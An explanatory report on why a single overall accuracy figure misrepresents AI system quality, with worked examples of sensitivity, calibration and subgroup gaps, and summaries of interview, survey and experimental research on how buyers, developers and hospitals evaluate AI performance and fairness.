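# Overall accuracy as a measure of AI quality, and what it leaves out about fairness and subgroup performance

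## Accuracy figures and subgroup evaluation: the basic measures

Overall accuracy is the share of test cases that an AI system gets right, with every case counted equally. It is the simplest numerical measure of how well a system works, and sellers can advertise it without explanation. Disaggregated evaluation measures the same system separately for different parts of the population, such as women and men, or the patients of each hospital that uses it. The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same system.

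Suppose a hospital wants software that searches patient records and flags people who may have a certain disease, so that a doctor can examine them. The vendor correctly reports an accuracy of 96%, but the tool misses two out of every five ill patients, and four out of five ill patients from one minority. The hospital can't work out either miss rate from the accuracy figure, and if it compares products by accuracy alone, it may never ask for them.

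The vendor's 96% is a headline figure, the single overall performance number that people use to advertise or judge a system, whatever the measure. The buyers are external stakeholders, people outside the development team whose judgement matters to it. Investors, regulators and members of the public can also be external stakeholders.

### One table, several measures

The vendor tested the tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 had the disease.

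| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Healthy | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 30 of the 50 ill patients and 930 of the 950 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it finds, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 930 out of 950, or about 98%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, is 20 out of 950, or about 2%.

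Accuracy lands close to specificity and far from sensitivity because the healthy outnumber the ill nineteen to one. The share of a group that truly has the condition is its base rate, 5% in this case, and accuracy is a weighted average of the other two figures:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

When the base rate is low, sensitivity has little effect on accuracy. A tool that never flags anyone has a sensitivity of zero and an accuracy of 95%, one point below the vendor's product. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a real model on accuracy by calling everyone low risk. Accuracy also changes with the base rate even when the tool stays the same. On a ward where 400 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same sensitivity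 and specificity give an accuracy of about 83%. A rival product that scored 90% on that ward would be the better of the two there, even though its figure is lower than the vendor's 96%.

Most such tools produce a score, often a probability, and flag patients whose score passes a chosen threshold. Suppose the vendor lowers the threshold, and the tool now finds 45 of the 50 ill patients but wrongly flags 105 healthy ones. Accuracy drops to 89%, but whether the tool has got worse depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as alarming a healthy one, the second setting is better despite its lower accuracy, because it causes 5 × 9 + 105 = 150 units of harm, while the first causes 20 × 9 + 20 = 200.

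The nine-to-one ratio is realistic. Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often recommend a threshold of 10% for it, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX at this threshold caught 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours. Its accuracy was 79%. The imaginary hospital tool's accuracy is 17 points higher, but it misses 40% of its cases, while ADNEX missed fewer than 5%.

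Accuracy can also reward wrong probabilities. If a patient's true chance of illness is 30% and the threshold for flagging is 10%, a model with the correct probability flags the patient, which counts as a mistake seven times in ten. A model that wrongly puts the chance at 5% does not flag the patient and scores better. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy an "improper" measure at most thresholds that matter in medicine. They observed this effect with ADNEX, where correcting the probabilities to fit the test population raised sensitivity but lowered accuracy.

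Two more measures, AUC and calibration, require the scores themselves, because the table records only who crossed the threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. It stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. With 50 ill and 950 healthy patients, there are 47,500 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the ill patient has the higher score in 42,750 of them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among 100 patients to whom the tool gives a 20% probability of illness, about 20 should turn out to be ill.

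A system can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the test, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would put even a woman almost certain to have cancer below the threshold, but the AUC wouldn't change, because the patients would stay in the same order.

Researchers disagree about how much AUC is worth. Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that it is misleading when a condition is rare, but they add that no AUC value is high enough to establish that a model is useful. The journal version of their work, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists AUC as essential to report, alongside a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases and non-cases, and a measure of clinical utility, which accounts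 for the consequences of errors. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues are less enthusiastic about AUC in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022). AUC averages over a range of thresholds, but a hospital will use only one, so for a particular application they prefer sensitivity paired with precision (the share of flagged patients who are truly ill) at several thresholds. Neither group thinks AUC alone is enough to decide whether to use a system.

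### What a bare figure leaves out

A figure is decontextualised when it is reported without the test data, measure, threshold, population or consequences of errors needed to interpret it. The hospital's buyers would have to ask which records the vendor used to arrive at "96%", whether the number is overall accuracy or another measure such as AUC, what threshold the vendor set, and how common the disease was among the tested patients and is among their own. They would also have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case.

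Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI start-up founders, describe a tendency among outsiders to treat "decontextualized accuracy metrics as a superficial indicator for AI quality". They argue that an accuracy figure may look objective, but somebody chose the formula and the data, and its practical meaning depends on how serious each kind of error is.

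Of these things, the test data are probably the hardest for a buyer to guess. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising claims in the United States, brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than chance. The agency's notice on the settlement, FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), attributes the problem to the developers having trained or tuned the underlying model for academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. Workado settled, so these remain allegations. The final order forbids the company to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

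To read accuracy as fitness for use, a person has to assume a good deal, and Hutchinson and colleagues set the assumptions out one by one:

- Only the consequences of the predictions matter, so that how the developers obtained their data, say, is beside the point.
- The setting, including the staff who act on the output, reduces to the information fed into the model, its prediction and the right answer.
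- Once the model has made its prediction, nothing else about the person concerned bears on the evaluation.
- Effects on different people fit on a single scale and can be averaged.
- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble what the system will meet in use.

The third of these steps discards information about subgroups. An evaluator who keeps only the prediction and the right answer cannot separate the results by sex or age.

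Overall accuracy still works well for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know which of two learning methods generalises better can run both on the same held-out data and compare their scores. Hutchinson and colleagues call this learner-centric evaluation. The hospital is using a measure suited to that comparison for a different problem, which is finding out what will happen to its own patients.

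### Splitting the figure by group

A subgroup is a part of the population defined by one or more traits, such as sex, age, race, language or hospital. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of why to evaluate subgroups separately. A test set has 90 cases from one group and 10 from another, and the system gets all 90 right and all 10 wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for the second group is zero.

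Real differences are usually less extreme and easier to overlook. Here, the same 1,000 hospital patients are split into a majority group and a minority group, and the disease is equally common in both.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Ill | 40 | 10 |
| Ill and flagged | 28 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 20% |
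| False positive rate | 2.1% | 2.1% |

A subgroup gap is the difference between a system's performance on two subgroups by the same measure. In this table, the gap is 2.5 percentage points by accuracy, 50 by sensitivity and zero by false positive rate. An evaluator who broke down only accuracy by group would report a worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst) of 94% and might stop there. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate for the minority, one point higher.

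Evaluators who break results down by subgroup still have to choose a measure, and the choice depends on who bears the errors. Barocas and colleagues use the example of a face-recognition lock on an office door. A false positive harms the employer by letting a stranger in, while a false negative shuts out an employee. Someone who compares only one of the two error rates across groups will miss any difference in the other.

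How error rates are presented affects how large a gap seems. If the lock wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, a non-binary employee is ten times as likely as a woman to be wrongly locked out. The gap seems smaller when described as nine percentage points, and smaller still when the same results are given as success rates of 99% and 90%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face-recognition products, has warned of a "high-nineties" effect, in which readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100.

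The minority group's sensitivity of 20% is based on ten ill patients, so one more correct flag would have raised it to 30%. Subgroup figures are often unstable in this way. Arithmetic limits how far a subgroup's figure can differ from the average, and that limit depends heavily on the subgroup's size.

### Unequal performance and unequal outcomes

People who call an AI system unfair may mean that it works worse for some people than for others, which is unequal performance. They may also mean that some people get less out of it, such as fewer loans or follow-up examinations, whatever its error rates. This is unequal treatment or outcome. The hospital tool is open to both complaints. It finds a smaller share of the sick patients in the minority, and it flags 3% of minority patients against 5.5% of the majority, although the disease is equally common in both groups. But outcomes can differ even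 when performance is equal. If the disease were twice as common in the minority, a tool that made no mistakes would flag minority patients at twice the rate.

Researchers on medical AI measure fairness both by comparing performance across groups and by criteria that ignore whether predictions were right, such as requiring a system to select equal shares of each group. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 fairness measures from 41 studies, 47 of the first kind and 15 of the second. (The journal version, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), has 63 measures from 42 studies.) Another review, *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), found that about 68% of the group-fairness measures in the work it covered compared performance and 31% required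 equal shares.

According to Matos and colleagues, the choice between them depends on whether one accepts the recorded outcomes as a fair account of the population. They give the example of a program that predicted American patients' future health needs and underestimated those of Black patients. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, so it did not account for unequal access to care. A test that treated cost as the right answer might have found no subgroup gap.

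Approving an equal share of each group can also do harm. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, discuss simulations of lending in which equal approval rates led a lender to give a disadvantaged group many loans that its members couldn't repay. The defaults sometimes left the group worse off than before. Equalising false positive rates avoided this. The main fairness measures can almost never all be met at once, so an evaluator has to defend a choice among them.

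Under one definition of fairness, overall accuracy is the fairness measure. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, contrast group fairness, which requires similar error rates across groups, with a simplified version of individual fairness, under which the fairest system has the lowest error rates for the largest share of individuals. Someone who holds the second view will want the highest overall accuracy, with each person counted equally, and won't consider a gap between groups a sufficient reason to accept lower accuracy.

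A performance gap between subgroups doesn't prove unfairness. Matos and colleagues expect performance to vary somewhat between groups. Barocas and colleagues note that a system's output may also stereotype or demean people, which error rates aren't designed to detect, so the absence of a gap doesn't prove fairness either.

### Three questions for the evidence

Do external stakeholders judge AI systems by a single accuracy figure without context, and if so, why? Interviews and field studies can reveal buyers' and investors' reasons. Surveys and choice experiments can measure how much weight people give to accuracy relative to other factors, although people's answers may not match what they buy.

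Reviews of published documents can show how often developers report subgroup results, but not whether a focus on overall accuracy leads them to neglect subgroup evaluation. A result may be missing for many reasons, and telling them apart requires interviews with the people who did the work. Training experiments address the related question of what happens to subgroups when developers select models for their average score.

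Several kinds of evidence help show whether breaking results down by group changes the verdict on a system. Arithmetic limits how far subgroups can differ from the average, and tests of finished systems measure how far they do differ. Causal and statistical analyses help separate real gaps from misleading ones. Only cases of systems in use can show whether anyone decided differently after seeing the subgroup figures.

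## Interviews and field studies: why buyers and investors ask for one number

Most of the direct testimony that buyers and investors want a single high figure comes from the people who sell to them. Founders of AI start-ups see how investors respond to different numbers in pitch meetings, but those who have made a figure look better than it is also have a motive to say that investors insisted on it. A few researchers have spoken to buyers themselves, in a hospital and in American city governments, and were given a rather different account.

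### Founders and their investors

Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 young American AI companies, mostly in health care, business analytics and fitness. According to the entrepreneurs, some investors and clients understood AI, but most either couldn't assess a system technically or had no interest in doing so. Many of them still had a firm idea of what a good accuracy figure was. One entrepreneur said the company had to make sure its figure was "90% or above".

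The same entrepreneur said that if top-3 accuracy was too low, the company could report top-5 accuracy instead. Top-3 accuracy counts a case as correct if the right answer is among the system's three best guesses. Top-5 accuracy allows five guesses, so it can't be lower. If the right answer is among the first three guesses in 84 cases out of 100, and is the fourth or fifth guess in another 7, the company can advertise either 84% or 91% for the same system. The entrepreneur said that people see a 9 and don't think about what the number measures.

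Another entrepreneur had trained his company's models on varied data so that they would work better on new cases, and his accuracy figures came out lower than those of rivals who used one uniform data set. Figures from different test populations aren't comparable, but outsiders compared them anyway, and his company lost credibility. This is the closest example in the interviews of a headline figure leading people to overlook subgroups, because the company suffered for including variation that its rivals had left out. However, he was talking about variability in general, not about any demographic group.

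It is hard to say how common such experiences are. Winecoff and Watkins cite four of their 23 interviewees on pressure over how to report accuracy. The other 19 may have felt no such pressure, or the subject may not have come up, since the interviewers adapted their questions to each person's job. Winecoff and Watkins did not intend the sample to represent start-ups in general, and they say that more interviews could have added something new on every theme.

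They explain the founders' behaviour using the sociology of organisations. A new company needs legitimacy, which means that outsiders see its conduct as proper by the standards of its field. Investors can't easily verify its technology, so it signals quality in forms they recognise, such as calling the product "AI" or reporting a figure above 90%. Scientific detail can be the wrong signal. Two entrepreneurs said that investors had dismissed presentations on the merits of their technology as "science projects" or "high school projects".

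The management scholar Christine Oliver classified how organisations respond to such pressure, from full compliance to open resistance. One response is concealment, in which a company appears to conform but works differently in private. Winecoff and Watkins put the founders' inflated talk in this category because many of the same people described rigorous work behind the scenes, such as selecting data carefully and checking that their systems were valid. One company had academics validate its models independently.

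In Oliver's scheme, defiance is open refusal. One entrepreneur ignored the usual marketing advice and filled the product's website with scientific references, because the references attracted the right early customers. Others raised money through crowdfunding, partly to keep venture capitalists from controlling the business. Oliver expected defiance when people have little to lose by it, and these founders had other sources of money or customers who liked rigour.

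A company can advertise a crude accuracy figure and still test its product well. The entrepreneur who talked about top-5 accuracy was one of three whose companies had designed their algorithms to work equally well across demographic groups. Several interviewees thought fairness would help them sell to international clients. Others thought race was irrelevant to their product, or that racial bias was a priority only in fields such as health care and finance. Some companies worked on subgroup performance despite the demand for a single high accuracy figure, but that demand gave them little reason to publish what they found.

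Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, heard something similar from 17 people at start-ups, listed companies, a city analytics office and a venture capital firm. They report that teams often use model accuracy to appease investors, citing the chief operating officer of a small diagnostics company and the venture investor. The investor's agreement makes the claim considerably more credible, because investors are the people being appeased. Hopkins and Booth also raise the possibility that teams neglect the diversity of their data to reach the accuracy that investors expect.

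In their clearest case of a team holding back varied data, the cause was the cost of retraining, not investors' demand for one number. A pet-care start-up that analysed videos of dogs found that performance dropped unpredictably when it retrained its model on a larger collection. A richer company can train the same model several times and keep the best version. The start-up couldn't afford to, so it avoided adding new and more diverse data until its users' needs forced it to.

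### A radiology department tries five tools

Radiologists should be harder than most buyers to persuade with a single accuracy figure. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a major American hospital, observing how 23 managers, most of them also radiologists, assessed five AI tools that the department might adopt. The tools included one that outlined brain tumours on scans, one that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and one that looked for cancer in mammograms.

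All five tools came with high scores on standard accuracy measures such as AUC, and the managers at first evaluated them mainly on those measures. When the department tried the tools in its own pilot studies, none met expectations.

The managers found the explanation in the labels. To calculate an AUC, developers need to know which test cases are true cases, and in these tools the "truth" was a label supplied by a qualified expert. An evaluator can check such a label if a later test can settle the matter, but no such test exists for bone age. Radiologists compare the X-ray with an atlas of reference images, but different doctors use different atlases. They disagree with one another, and the same radiologist may read the same image differently on another day. A tool can therefore score very well by reproducing one set of readings almost perfectly, and still give answers that the doctors who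 have to use it think are wrong.

Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between know-what, the answer an expert writes down, and know-how, the practices experts use to reach an answer and deal with doubt. The mammogram tool received a single mammogram, while a radiologist draws on many sources of medical information and can ask for an ultrasound, an MRI scan or a biopsy before deciding. The labels recorded the expert's conclusion but none of this work.

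This evidence is stronger than the founders' recollections in one respect, because the researchers watched buyers over many months. But it comes from a single department, so surveys of hospitals are a better guide to how common local trials are. The managers' discovery was also about labels rather than subgroups. Results broken down by age or sex would have relied on the same uncertain labels and been open to the same doubt.

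Lebovitz and colleagues also describe how such figures reach the public. The creators of a tool for detecting lung cancer reported an AUC of 0.944, and the *New York Times* reported in a headline that AI had taken a test to detect lung cancer and "Got an A". Economists have used the highest scores for tasks such as image recognition and translation to predict which occupations AI will automate. Researchers and journalists simplify the result further as they repeat it, so readers may see the score without learning how the tool was tested.

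### City governments

City employees who buy AI systems hardly mention accuracy. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 of them in seven cities. For a large purchase, a city usually publishes its requirements and invites proposals. In one city, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its project plan and its team's qualifications, then met to choose three for a live demonstration.

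Price was a central consideration throughout. IT staff checked whether the software was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. They didn't usually ask whether its predictions were valid, or whether its training data resembled the city's data. These reviews date from a time when buyers could assume that software did what its programmers had written it to do.

Employees in cities without AI standards were often unsure what to ask. According to several anecdotes, vendors didn't provide even basic information unless someone asked for it. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Cheap and free tools often weren't reviewed, because many cities let employees buy anything below a certain price on their own authority.

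Nobody asked for an accuracy figure or subgroup results in purchases like these, so one can't have replaced the other. Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more expertise than small ones. Three of the seven cities had already changed their procedures for AI. Some had borrowed questions from the AI FactSheet, a vendor form drawn up by the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments.

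The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions, including ones about training data and performance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, read 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. In 21 of the 39 forms the vendor gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure without giving a value. Other vendors gave an overall score but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public data set, so an agency had no common basis for comparing products.

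The public employees wanted different things from the form. A finance specialist in a small city had no interest in how the AI worked and wanted to know how it would solve the city's problem. An AI programme manager in a larger city was always thinking about training data and the greater risk to women and people of colour. Vendors knew that the coalition would make their answers public and searchable, and many wrote them as advertising. When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70 to 90 percent, a figure that a buyer may well want but that doesn't measure mistakes.

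Kuehnert and colleagues studied vendors that had chosen to fill in the form and may be more open than most. Even so, their evidence shows vendors offering a bare accuracy figure in reply to an open question, whereas the founders said that outsiders demand it.

### Teams that try to measure subgroups

Developers who want to evaluate a system by subgroup also have to deal with customers. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers took teams through the choices involved in designing a disaggregated evaluation, using questions proposed by Barocas and colleagues.

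Customers strongly influenced the choice of measure. One team was building a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. The fraud specialists wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to flag nearly every client. "The customer defines what is the best metric," said the team's technical manager, and a colleague admitted that the team had given in to the commercial view. Nobody had consulted the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag.

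Participants chose groups partly by how badly errors might harm them and partly for business reasons. They asked which failures would look worst in a newspaper headline, which were easy to fix, and which markets mattered most to the company. One participant gave the example of British English speakers, whose problems the team could address quickly, although they are unlikely to be the group the system serves worst. Several companies ranked languages by commercial opportunity and launched their products in that order.

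Many teams had no suitable data. Privacy rules restricted what they could collect about users' age, sex or race, and some teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their own data. One participant objected that this would produce a sample of people who type and talk like the ones building the system. Another team had no budget for additional testing. In a later summary of the research, Madaio (2022) reports that participants said resources were available only when the evaluation also served the company's business aims.

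Most of these obstacles would remain even if customers stopped caring about accuracy. A team without demographic data, for example, can't produce subgroup results. Earlier work also suggests that data are the main difficulty. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. According to Hopkins and Booth's summary of the findings, practitioners were more concerned with collecting diverse data, while academic researchers concentrated on removing bias from models.

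Specialists face similar limits. *Pragmatic Fairness* draws on interviews with 21 machine learning fairness experts from universities and companies, who described competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to persuade colleagues. Under these constraints, people evaluating fairness in industry settle for a good enough evaluation rather than the best one.

These experts specialised in fairness, whereas Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) also wanted to reach practitioners who did not already care about it. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, they left the word "fairness" out of their recruitment messages. They interviewed 26 practitioners, whose projects spanned 23 countries, and asked how they checked whether a system was fair. Eleven used general performance measures such as accuracy or F1, which combines precision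 and sensitivity in a single figure. Twelve did little or no evaluation of fairness, and only three used measures designed for it, such as comparisons of error rates between groups.

One AI researcher said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Boufaied and colleagues treat the remark as confusing accuracy with fairness, and the researcher doesn't seem to have been defending accuracy as a form of individual fairness. Some of the eleven may also have named accuracy because it was the only thing they measured.

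Clients mattered in this study too. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees did not consider fairness when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines. One engineer said the team talked to the client when it needed more time, didn't measure fairness, and was mainly concerned with performance. A data science manager said fairness would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement. The interviewees averaged only about four and a half years' experience, and several were researchers, so the proportions may not hold for large commercial teams.

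### Four explanations

The interviews suggest several reasons why outsiders rely on a headline figure, and each calls for a different remedy.

Buyers may ask for one number because they can't check quality themselves. Founders say investors can't, and some city employees say the same about themselves. Expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. The radiologists knew far more about their subject than most buyers do, and they too began with summary measures. They learned more once they could run the tools in their own department. City employees often can't do that because they have to sign a contract before they get access to the system. If this explanation is right, a trial before purchase would help more than a longer list of statistics.

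Even a buyer who could understand a detailed evaluation might want one number, because it ranks the products. Subgroup results may not produce a ranking, because if one product works better for women and another for men, somebody has to decide how much each difference matters. This wish to compare products hurt the founder with the varied data. Machine-learning competitions avoid his problem by testing everyone on the same data, and vendors could do the same if buyers agreed on a public test set.

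Familiar cut-offs may also reassure people. Someone who only wanted to rank products would see little difference between 89% and 91%, but someone who wanted a score in the 90s would accept only the second. The evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of a few founders' impressions of their audience. Subgroup measures can have familiar cut-offs too. Winecoff and Watkins point to the "80% rule", an American guideline for spotting employment discrimination, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. AI researchers have often adopted the figure without its legal context, and a buyer could come to treat it as uncritically as an accuracy of 90%.

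The last explanation is that nobody asks for subgroup results. It has the broadest support, from city employees, developers whose clients set the requirements, and teams with no budget for the work. It could also hold even if accuracy impressed nobody. Asking for subgroup results may not produce them, since most vendors gave no performance results even when the FactSheet asked for them. Asked about bias, one vendor replied that a mandatory human review took care of it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating such answers as the start of a conversation. One agency employee told them that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap.

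Interviews can't establish how much each explanation contributes. A founder can report that investors never asked about subgroups, but can't know what those investors would have done with subgroup results. None of these researchers varied the information given to buyers to see whether their choices changed. Only two of the 40 people interviewed in the two studies of smaller companies were investors, so claims about what investors want rest mostly on founders' recollections.

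### In defence of a common yardstick

A non-expert can reasonably rely on one number. A person choosing among dozens of products can't study each one's statistics, and a rough measure that applies to all of them may lead to decent choices with little effort. A non-expert may also have a different question. An investor wants to know whether a company will make money, and a table of error rates by age and sex may not help much with that. It was also sensible for the finance specialist to ask only whether a product would solve the city's problem.

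This works only if sellers use the same measure on the same test data, and the buyer uses the figure to draw up a shortlist rather than to make the final decision. The radiology department came fairly close to meeting the second condition, since its managers looked at reported accuracy and then tried the tools themselves. The founders described failures of the first condition. One company could change its measure until it got a 9, and another competed with rivals who had used easier data.

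Buyers can also save effort by trusting someone else's inspection. The founder with the varied data said that his customers were more receptive to approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, than to statistics. Approval contains even less information than an accuracy figure, but an official has looked at the evidence behind it. It is also expensive, and some founders tried to operate in areas where they wouldn't need it. Public agencies similarly rely on SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a sign that a vendor's organisation meets basic requirements. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, no comparable certification exists for bias, so an agency that wants to know how a system treats different groups has to ask the vendor.

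## Surveys and choice experiments: what people weigh when they judge an AI system

A hospital can test an AI system on its own patients' records to see how well it works for different groups, without relying on the vendor. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report doing this. Their reports can be consistent with the interviews, in which buyers rarely asked for subgroup results, because a hospital can truthfully report checking for bias after one comparison on one model.

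### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys US hospitals every year about their information technology. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, analysed the answers for 2023 and 2024. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. ASTP defines predictive AI as models that classify people or give them a risk score, such as the chance of readmission. The table shows how many of the hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it.

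| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals that did any checking hardly changed, but those that checked covered more of their models. Thorough bias checks spread faster than thorough accuracy checks, so the gap between them shrank from 19 percentage points to 14. This is weak evidence against the idea that hospitals' interest in accuracy is displacing subgroup evaluation, since it covers only one year's change.

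In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias. That leaves about 3% who said their hospital had evaluated no models for accuracy, and about 5% who said the same about bias. So about six points of the eight-point gap between accuracy (82%) and bias (74%) come from more respondents not knowing about bias, and only about two come from more hospitals saying they hadn't checked for it.

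The respondents' jobs may explain this. AHA wants the survey answered by the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, but other people often evaluate the models. According to ASTP, 66% of hospitals held a committee or task force for predictive AI accountable for evaluation, and only 41% named IT staff. Some respondents who answered "yes" may have had little more information than those who answered "don't know".

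The meaning of a survey answer also depends on how the question is worded. The AHA (2025) questionnaire gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, so a hospital that checks "accuracy" may know how many ill patients its tool misses. The questionnaire's example of a bias check is "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". The hypothetical hospital tool described earlier would pass that check even though it misses far more of the minority's ill patients.

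### Why the published figures differ

Two often-quoted figures from the 2023 survey are lower than ASTP's. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) summarises a *Health Affairs* article in which Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive adds that these hospitals tested the models on their own health system's data.

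The most likely explanation is that Nong and colleagues counted only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. ASTP's 2023 figures on that definition are 63% and 44%. In the same survey, fewer than half of these hospitals checked most of their models for bias, but nearly three-quarters checked at least a few.

The result also depends on which hospitals are counted. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the 2024 answers in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and found that 65.6% of hospitals evaluated most or all of their predictive models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. ASTP's figures were 71% and 57%. The paper counted 1,752 hospitals as model users, including some whose models ran outside the records system, while ASTP counted 1,587. Hospitals that haven't built their models into the records system have probably invested less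 in them and may check them less.

Everson and colleagues also counted how many of three checks each hospital did on most of its models: testing accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring the model once it was in use. About 47% of hospitals did all three, 33% did none, and the other 20% did one or two. This pattern looks more like a difference in resources than a preference for accuracy. If that preference were the main reason hospitals neglected subgroups, many more of them should have checked accuracy alone.

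The hospitals that lag behind fit this explanation. Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to report local checks, and so were critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from other hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to run local checks if they had built their own tools than if they used an algorithm from their records vendor. Nong told McDill that poorer hospitals often buy models off the shelf, which developers may have designed for quite different patients. Local tests would probably be especially informative for these hospitals, which are probably also the least able to run them.

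According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest that a hospital might not evaluate its models thoroughly because of cost, a lack of technical capacity or financial incentive, underestimating the harm, or thinking that nobody requires it. Being impressed by the vendor's accuracy figure isn't on the list, but these are the researchers' suggestions, not reasons that hospitals gave.

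Only 58% of hospitals responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. ASTP gave more weight to responses from the kinds of hospital that were less likely to respond, based on size, ownership, location and similar traits. This weighting can't correct for differences in attitude among otherwise similar hospitals, where staff who are proud of their AI committee may be more willing to fill in the survey.

The 2025 survey had a response rate of 55%. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, most often to write up conversations between doctors and patients. Their article covers which tools hospitals use and who developed them, but not whether hospitals evaluated them. AHA did ask about evaluation, and for generative AI it gave "usefulness of generated text"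 as its example of accuracy. Usefulness has no agreed formula, so the answers will be even harder to compare than those about predictive models.

### Rating a cancer detector

Experiments can show whether seeing subgroup figures changes how people judge an AI system. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races, A and B.

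Each question began with background on two preliminary models, each trained on the patients of one race. In one example, the model for Race A was 88% accurate and the model for Race B 78%, and the hospital had three times as much training data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
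|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal | 88% | 78% |

The 28 questions paired each of seven versions of the preliminary accuracies with each of four versions of the data quantities. Some versions left the information out.

When participants knew nothing about the preliminary models' accuracy, they rated the system with equal accuracy at the higher level as the fairest. When the preliminary models were equally accurate, they rated both equal systems fairer than the unequal one. But when the preliminary models differed in accuracy by ten points, the unequal system got the highest average rating. Its lead over the system that was equal at the average was statistically significant, though its lead over the one that was equal at the higher level was less certain.

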